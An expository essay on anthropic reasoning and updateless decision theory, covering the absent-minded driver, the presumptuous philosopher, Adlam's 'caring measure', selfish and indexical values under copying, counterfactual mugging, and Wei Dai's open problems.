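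### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's choice doesn't affect how often she wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) introduced a puzzle in which a driver's decision affects how many times he will face it. He passes junction X and then junction Y. Turning off at X is worth 0, turning off at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

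Before setting out, he can plan to continue with probability p at any junction he sees. He passes both with probability p² and turns off at Y with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

The trouble starts when he sees a junction. Under this plan he always reaches X and reaches Y two times out of three. The odds that he is at X are therefore 1 to 2/3, a probability of 3/5. From X, a new value of p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From Y, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. If he keeps the 3/5 fixed and chooses p again, he maximises

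(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 8/5 + 6p/5 − 9p²/5

The maximum is at p = 1/3. By this calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction averages only 1 per trip.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that planning and acting involve different considerations but denied that there is any paradox. Their driver chooses only what to do at the junction in front of him and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he follows the plan at the other junction, continuing with probability 2/3. If he is at X, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and turning off is worth 0. If he is at Y, continuing is worth 1 and turning off is worth 4. With a 3/5 chance of being at X, continuing averages (3/5) × 2 + (2/5)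 × 1 = 1.6 and turning off averages (2/5) × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), the same three economists say that, in general, the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Under UDT the driver never needs to calculate the 3/5. The world program runs S on the same input at each junction he reaches, and S picks the p that maximises 4p − 3p². In September 2009 Dai compared this with the game theorists' solution and found theirs more complicated and less reliable. Several choices can pass their test when only one is the best plan. If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is always to continue, but no choice passes their test. Someone who always continues gives each junction a probability of 1/2, so turning off would average 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. Someone who always turns off knows he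 must be at X, where continuing would bring him 4.

One of Dai's readers tried to keep using a probability of being at X by letting it vary with p. That probability is then 1/(1 + p), and the driver's expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. This formula is right for a separate bet at each junction but wrong for the trip, because a driver who reaches Y has come to two junctions but collects only one payoff. He averages about 1.28 per trip when p is 0.53, compared with 1.33 when p is 2/3. Others in the discussion still found UDT unsatisfying as an account of belief, since it gives the right decision without using any belief about which junction the driver is at.

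### A dollar or a life

Dai also applied UDT to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who favours whichever theory predicts more observers. In this version, theory T1 predicts a trillion trillion observers and T2 predicts a trillion times as many, and physicists have no other reason to prefer one. A one-dollar experiment would decide between them. If people skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, they will build a power plant that blows up and kills someone.

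Under UDT, the two theories keep equal weights because you don't update on the fact that you exist. But S runs about a trillion times as often in the T2 worlds, so its output has about a trillion times as many consequences there. If you skip the experiment, then for every person who dies as a result under T1, a trillion people each save a dollar under T2. UDT therefore applies the philosopher's factor of a trillion to the dollars saved, not to the probability of T2.

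Whether you should skip the experiment therefore depends on whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a death. Dai compared this with Yudkowsky's question of whether it is better to torture one person or let a vast number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. If you add up benefits and harms, you skip the experiment, as the philosopher advises. If you care about averages, like one of Armstrong's Beauties, you compare a dollar per decision with a death per decision and pay the dollar.

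Dai concluded that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. People whose views about probability are firmer than their views about ethics could adjust their ethics to fit, while those with firmer ethical views could adjust their probabilities. Dai had gone back and forth between the two approaches, and he acknowledged that someone might reject such a close link between ethics and belief.

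### Are anthropic probabilities preferences in disguise?

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, reaches a similar view from the philosophy of physics. If you wake up without a clock, you don't know what time it is, but you can reason about the biological process that woke you when it did. Adlam calls this uncertainty only superficially self-locating. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if you know everything about the world except which of several identical people you are. No process put "you" into one of those bodies, so there is no such process for your probabilities to describe.

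Adlam imagines an experimenter who makes five copies of a sleeping person and assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. For a year the copies lie in comas and receive food in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, before they can notice their size, each must bet on which number he was assigned. Their states of mind are identical, so they must all use the same strategy. If every copy's winnings count equally, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If winnings count in proportion to body mass, they should bet on 10, because the copy with that number outweighs the two copies numbered 1 combined.

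Valuing people by weight is eccentric, but nothing in the experiment could show that it is a mistake. Your betting probabilities follow from how much you decide each copy's winnings matter, and no further evidence can correct them. Adlam concludes that in practice these probabilities are a "caring measure" of how much you value what happens to each copy, and notes that Armstrong had observed something similar. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, takes the more traditional view that anthropic reasoning is a general problem about selection from any set of things, whether or not they are observers. But a ball is selected from an urn because someone draws it, and Adlam's pure cases involve no such draw.

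Adlam's argument is convincing when all the positions you might occupy are in the same world, as in the vaccine game. The presumptuous philosopher is a harder case because T1 and T2 can't both be true, so someone who bets on the wrong theory has made a mistake about physics, whatever they care about. UDT handles this through the fixed weights on worlds, so Dai's conclusion depends on where those weights come from. Dai suggested in 2007 that they too only express how much you care about each world. Preferences would then replace beliefs about physics as well as beliefs about which copy you are, which is much harder to accept.

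A LessWrong reader complained that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, but that it "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". Someone who goes through many copying experiments will observe certain frequencies, and the reader thought a theory should predict them. Dai replied with a thought experiment in which, each round, an experimenter makes copies B and C of a subject, A, and all three guess whether they are A. A correct guess earns cake, then B and C are deleted and A goes on to the next round. A will remember having been A every time, yet guessing "not A" wins twice as much cake in total. The reader objected that deleting people to change the frequencies is cheating, although Dai had relied on the same device in 1997. Dai's example shows that remembered frequencies can be a bad guide to choices, but UDT still doesn't predict what the reader should expect to observe.

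*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues for keeping anthropic probabilities even when they lead to odd bets. It defends combining SIA with evidential decision theory, under which Beauty would pay up to 80 cents for her ticket. Critics point out that she can lose money however the coin lands. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She values this at (2/3) × $10 − (1/3) × $20, which is zero, so a few extra cents persuade her to accept. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she ends up about $5 poorer either way.

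DiGiovanni answers that if Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would commit to refusing the later bet. If she can't, then on waking she believes that tails is more likely, and he sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday. But this makes her reflectively inconsistent, because on Sunday she has a reason to replace the way she will decide later. A reader, replying to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, thought that agents able to modify themselves would therefore become updateless and also give up their indexical values, the preferences that refer to "me". The reader suggested that it would be strange if anthropic updating were correct and almost nobody did it. That doesn't refute DiGiovanni, since an agent can have practical reasons to stop using an accurate belief.

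DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that giving up SIA to avoid the sure loss would make Beauty's opinion about a coin depend on her decision theory and on how altruistic she is. This is because the loss arises only if she accepts evidential decision theory and cares about her other wakings as much as this one. DiGiovanni can't think of another subject where that would make sense. An updateless Beauty avoids this oddity, because her altruism changes the payoffs and leaves the coin's weight at 1/2. But she does so by not forming a new opinion about the coin when she wakes, and DiGiovanni thinks an agent needs such opinions whether or not any bet depends on them.

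## When each copy cares about itself

The copies in the vaccine game want the same thing, so one decision can serve them both. In the same message as the television and stereo game, Dai (2002) described a case where the players want different things, which he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Players A and B each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves five. If only one defects, he serves three months and the other serves ten years. Neither player remembers whether he is A or B.

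If you consider yourself to be both players, as Dai had proposed for the pi experiment, you should cooperate, because two years in total is better than ten. But suppose you care only about your own sentence. Whether you are A or B, defecting cuts it from a year to three months if you expect the other player to cooperate, and from ten years to five if you expect him to defect. Dai thought it obvious that self-interested players would defect, so he gave up the idea that you are both players at once.

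In his calculation, Dai had to write outcomes in the form "I'm A, and A gets three months and B gets ten years". The words "I'm A" are essential because the same pair of prison sentences is good for you if you are A and terrible if you are B. A preference that depends on which person you are is an indexical preference, and two exact copies who share such a preference want different outcomes.

UDT can't represent such preferences. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history in which A serves three months and B serves ten years doesn't specify which of them is "me". As Dai has pointed out, the function can still give one copy more weight than another, provided that the weights don't depend on what you later observe. That condition rules out having each copy favour whichever one he turns out to be.

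Finney's doubt about the television game applies here too. If the copies must choose alike, the only possible outcomes are one year each or five years each, and even a selfish player prefers one year. So the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fully separate caring about yourself from caring about both players. Dai later found a case that does, because only one copy has a choice.

### An egoist before and after copying

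The case comes from the discussion under the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011). You are about to be copied. One of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

Before the copying, an egoist has no reason to favour either of his two successors. If he gives himself an even chance of being the one who chooses, taking the single unit is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to him and giving away two units is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so he hopes the chooser will give them away. Then he wakes up and learns that he is the chooser. The other copy's pleasure is now someone else's, so he takes the single unit.

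Before the copying, he knows that one copy will get the choice and will choose selfishly, which he doesn't want. He therefore has a reason to turn himself into some other kind of agent while he still can, so he is not reflectively consistent. Both before and after the copying, someone who cares equally about both copies wants the chooser to give away two units.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

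In his post, Dai asks how one would program selfishness into an agent, and describes three designs. The first is an agent that cares only about its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, which tries to maximise the reward in its own stream of inputs. The second is a UDT agent whose makers write a detailed description of it into its utility function when they create it. It always cares about whoever fits that description. The third is a variant of UDT that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

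Dai tested the designs with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Being someone who pays is worth an average of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so before the toss you would want to be that kind of person. But once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100.

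A simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for heads and one for tails, at first gives each a probability of ½. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1 and refuses to pay. The agent with the shrinking circle also refuses, but for a different reason. It still gives the heads world its original weight, but it no longer cares about the person there, who saw the coin land heads. Before the toss, both agents would have preferred to be agents who pay. The agent with the fixed description pays because it still cares about the person in the heads world, who fits the description equally well.

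| What the agent cares about | Pays the $100? | What it does as the chooser after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | No | Takes one unit |
| Whoever fits a fixed description | Yes | Gives two units, if both copies fit |
| Whoever shares all its observations | No | Takes one unit |

Some readers were not convinced by the mugging. One doubted that it has a right answer and asked whether it was the only objection to caring about your own perceptions. Dai replied with the copied egoist. Another doubted that the full AIXI would refuse to pay, because it is unclear how to explain the problem to an agent that knows only programs and sequences of observations. Years later, a third asked whether preferences that don't refer to "me" would be any more consistent in someone who updates on what he sees. They wouldn't be in the mugging, because an altruist who wants the $10,000 for a charity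 also refuses to pay if he ignores the heads world once he has seen tails. The mugging therefore tests whether an agent keeps caring about worlds that its observations have ruled out, whatever it wants in them. The copying case is better evidence against selfishness, because an altruist passes the copying test even if he updates.

The agent with the fixed description does well in both cases, but Dai thought it couldn't be a model of human beings, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. One reader answered that a pointer would be enough. A position stored in a computer's memory picks out the right data in a file without describing the data, and still does so if you move the computer. In the same way, "the person this brain belongs to" picks out one person. The reply explains ordinary selfishness well but doesn't help with copies. If you duplicate the computer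 along with its files, each pointer picks out data on its own machine. Likewise, each copy of a person would care about itself, which makes the two copies rivals again.

Another reader saw no mystery, arguing that you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pains. Dai agreed that human selfishness might work this way. But this is the design that cares only about its own perceptions, so it has the same problems.

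### Freezing selfish values or rewinding them

An AI with a shrinking circle of concern would judge the design by its current values. It would see that future observations would change those values, so it would protect them by writing a permanent copy into its utility function. It would then be an agent with a fixed description. Dai suggested that humans may already have done something similar.

The result depends on when the egoist freezes his values. If he does so before the copying, his description of himself fits both copies, so the chooser gives away two units. If he waits until afterwards, each copy permanently favours itself.

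Dai thought a human could draw a different conclusion. People judge their way of deciding by its own standards, but also by what he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which nobody understands well. Someone might decide that it was a mistake to let observations narrow his concern, and try to undo it by returning his values to an earlier state. If he returns them to their state before his first observation, he cares about everyone again and is no longer selfish.

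One commenter asked whether people have selfish values or just act on an unspoken false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If it is a false belief, rewinding looks like correcting an error. But the commenter doubted that neuroscience could settle the question without a moral judgement about what counts as someone's true values.

Dai also mentioned that people might keep their "irrational" way of deciding because they don't want one that is too alien. He didn't choose among these options, and concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

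### The bomb in the left-hand box

The argument for freezing or rewinding is that you would have wanted it beforehand. Dai later discussed a version of Bomb, a puzzle that critics use against updateless theories, in which that argument comes too late. You must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100 and taking Left is free. A predictor who almost never errs has already simulated you, and has put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. You see a bomb in Left.

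In Dai's version, the simulated person also sees a bomb in Left, so when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. UDT chooses for both. If it takes Left on seeing a bomb, the simulation does so, the predictor leaves that box empty, and the real person pays nothing. If it takes Right, the real person finds a bomb in Left and pays $100 to take Right. UDT therefore takes Left.

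Someone with indexical preferences reasons differently. If he is the simulation, he will stop existing as soon as he chooses, so nothing he does matters to him. If he is real, taking Left will burn him. So he takes Right. A reader pointed out that even this person, before opening his eyes, would want to bind himself to take Left, and thought his only mistake was failing to make that useful commitment. Dai granted the first point. But the person can answer that he made no commitment, and that Right is the rational choice given what he cares about now. Dai didn't know how to reply without showing that indexically selfish values are somehow wrong, and the reader agreed that Right would then be rational.

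The reader then suggested that someone who has seen the bomb could still adopt UDT from that moment on. That person's utility function would count only the copies who saw a bomb without having committed themselves, with no reference to "me", and the reader expected it to recommend Right. Dai saw no error in this, but he said that the person would become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before making the change. Until the person decides, UDT doesn't fit their values. They probably couldn't make the commitment binding either without some future technology for modifying one's own mind.

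### Anticipating torture

Much of what people want for themselves depends on what they expect to experience. This creates a further difficulty, which Dai raised on LessWrong in September 2009, a month after he proposed UDT. Suppose you will be tortured in an hour. Should you use the hour to make as many copies of yourself as you can, none of whom will be tortured, so that you have less reason to anticipate the torture?

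With 99 copies, someone who treats his next experience as a random draw from all his successors would lower his expectation of torture from certainty to 1%, but the same torture would still take place. UDT can compare a world with one tortured person to a world with one tortured person and 99 others only if you first say how much you value each world, and a wish to avoid torture yourself doesn't determine those values. Dai thought you would have to decide how to value such worlds before you could switch to UDT, and he didn't have an answer.

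He suspected that anticipation evolved in a world without copying, and that it will mislead people once minds can be copied and merged. One idea was to fill the gaps in human preferences with whichever preferences would be most successful in evolution. But what succeeds depends on which parts of reality you look at. In worlds where lottery numbers always follow the digits of pi, evolution favours creatures who expect them to. The method would therefore need a way to weight the parts of reality, which was also a problem for UDASSA.

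Yudkowsky objected that UDT "tells us what to do" but not what to expect to see next. He added that if you never update, you keep giving weight to logical impossibilities, such as 2 + 2 = 5, even after you know they are impossible. Dai replied that in his version you do update on your own calculations, though not on input from outside. He accepted that UDT doesn't predict what you will see, and considered this a disadvantage. But he asked why it should be decisive for Yudkowsky, who wanted a decision theory mainly for designing a safe AI, and why an AI that knows what to do must also anticipate what it will see.

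Dai also explained why we can't simply add anticipation back to UDT. Suppose the absent-minded driver, after choosing at a junction, sees a sign that identifies the junction. His probability of seeing "X" on the sign should equal his probability of being at X now. If he has no indexical probability of being at X, he can't have an expectation about the sign either.

Dai's reply about AI is reasonable for a machine that doesn't care what it experiences, but it doesn't help people who do care. One reader said giving up his thread of experience would be much like dying. Dai said he probably wouldn't want to give his up either, but unless he did, or someone found a better theory, he expected to start making "some crazy decisions" once copying became possible. He suggested making a copy that runs on UDT, giving it most of your property, and living an ordinary life as one person under its protection.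 When another reader asked about the puzzle twelve years later, Dai knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on it.

### What a selfish person might commit to

In September 2023 Dai published a list of seven open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023). The first is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values, but humans seem to have them. Dai also asks whether different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. Another problem is that UDT agents reason from their own source code, which humans can't read. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

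Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied that indexical values may describe human psychology without being rational. She compared them with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days choose $100 immediately over $110 the next day. His earlier and later selves disagree, much as two copies in different rooms do. Kosoy thought it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that rational agents should settle such disagreements by negotiating with themselves.

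The comparison fits the copied egoist well, since he too changes his mind in a way he could have predicted. It helps less with someone who has already woken up as the chooser. He has nothing to gain from a deal now, and he can give the same answer as the person who sees the bomb. Kosoy also acknowledged that her theory has odd consequences for people. One way to reconcile it with human values would be to accept that only your best-off copy matters, so that a single untortured copy would make the torture of the others irrelevant. She disliked this option, and Dai still thought most of the problems on the list were wide open.

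Another reader proposed that anyone who doesn't know whether he is the original or a copy should serve the original. This gives the right answer in counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, because the simulation pays to benefit the original. But under this rule a copy must work for someone else while still calling himself selfish, and another reader doubted that there is always a clear original.

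The reader who had discussed the bomb with Dai suggested adding up the interests of all the copies, by calculating the value of a utility function that refers to "me" for each person who might be "me" and using the total. In simple cases, the reader argued, a selfish person would want to commit to this summed utility function before finding out who he is. In the copying case the totals are 1 and 2, so the chooser gives away two units. In the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma the totals are two years in prison and ten, so both players cooperate, as Dai's abandoned idea of being both players had recommended. The reader found less simple worlds more confusing, because two people who are identical under the utility function might still decide differently. Adding also makes a new copy with a pleasant life worth creating for its own sake, though a selfish person may not want to create one.

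Armstrong had argued in 2014 that no single rule of this kind can be the correct one. Suppose a coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails, and each can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 on tails. Jack is one of the two people who would exist on tails. On heads, the one person is equally likely to be Jack or the other. If Jack doesn't care about worlds without him, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to him, so he pays up to £2/3. If he regards whoever exists on heads as himself, because that person is an exact copy, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x and he pays only up to £1/2.

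Both versions of Jack are selfish in the everyday sense. Armstrong explains that everyday selfishness only partly describes what someone wants. It covers lives that don't branch, and people can extend it to copying in more than one way. The version who pays £1/2 would happily step into a teleporter that destroys him and builds a copy elsewhere, while the version who pays £2/3 might refuse.

This explains why arguments about what a selfish Beauty should pay never end. It doesn't settle which extension someone with everyday selfish values should adopt, or whether they should adopt one at all. Dai asked Armstrong whether he had meant to answer the questions from 2011, and Armstrong said he had not.

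In March 2024 Dai described, in the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, how the problem had arisen. He had removed every indexical from UDT because he found them too hard to think about. This "seemed great for a while", until it occurred to him that humans plausibly have indexical values, which may not be easy to translate into non-indexical ones.

In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, published in November 2025, Dai put decision theory near the top of a list of philosophical problems that still need clearer explanation (Dai, 2025). When a reader asked in the comments whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made progress on any of the problems, Dai mentioned work on decision theory by people around the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Most of that work came after he had moved on to other subjects,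 and he wasn't sure how much of it was progress.
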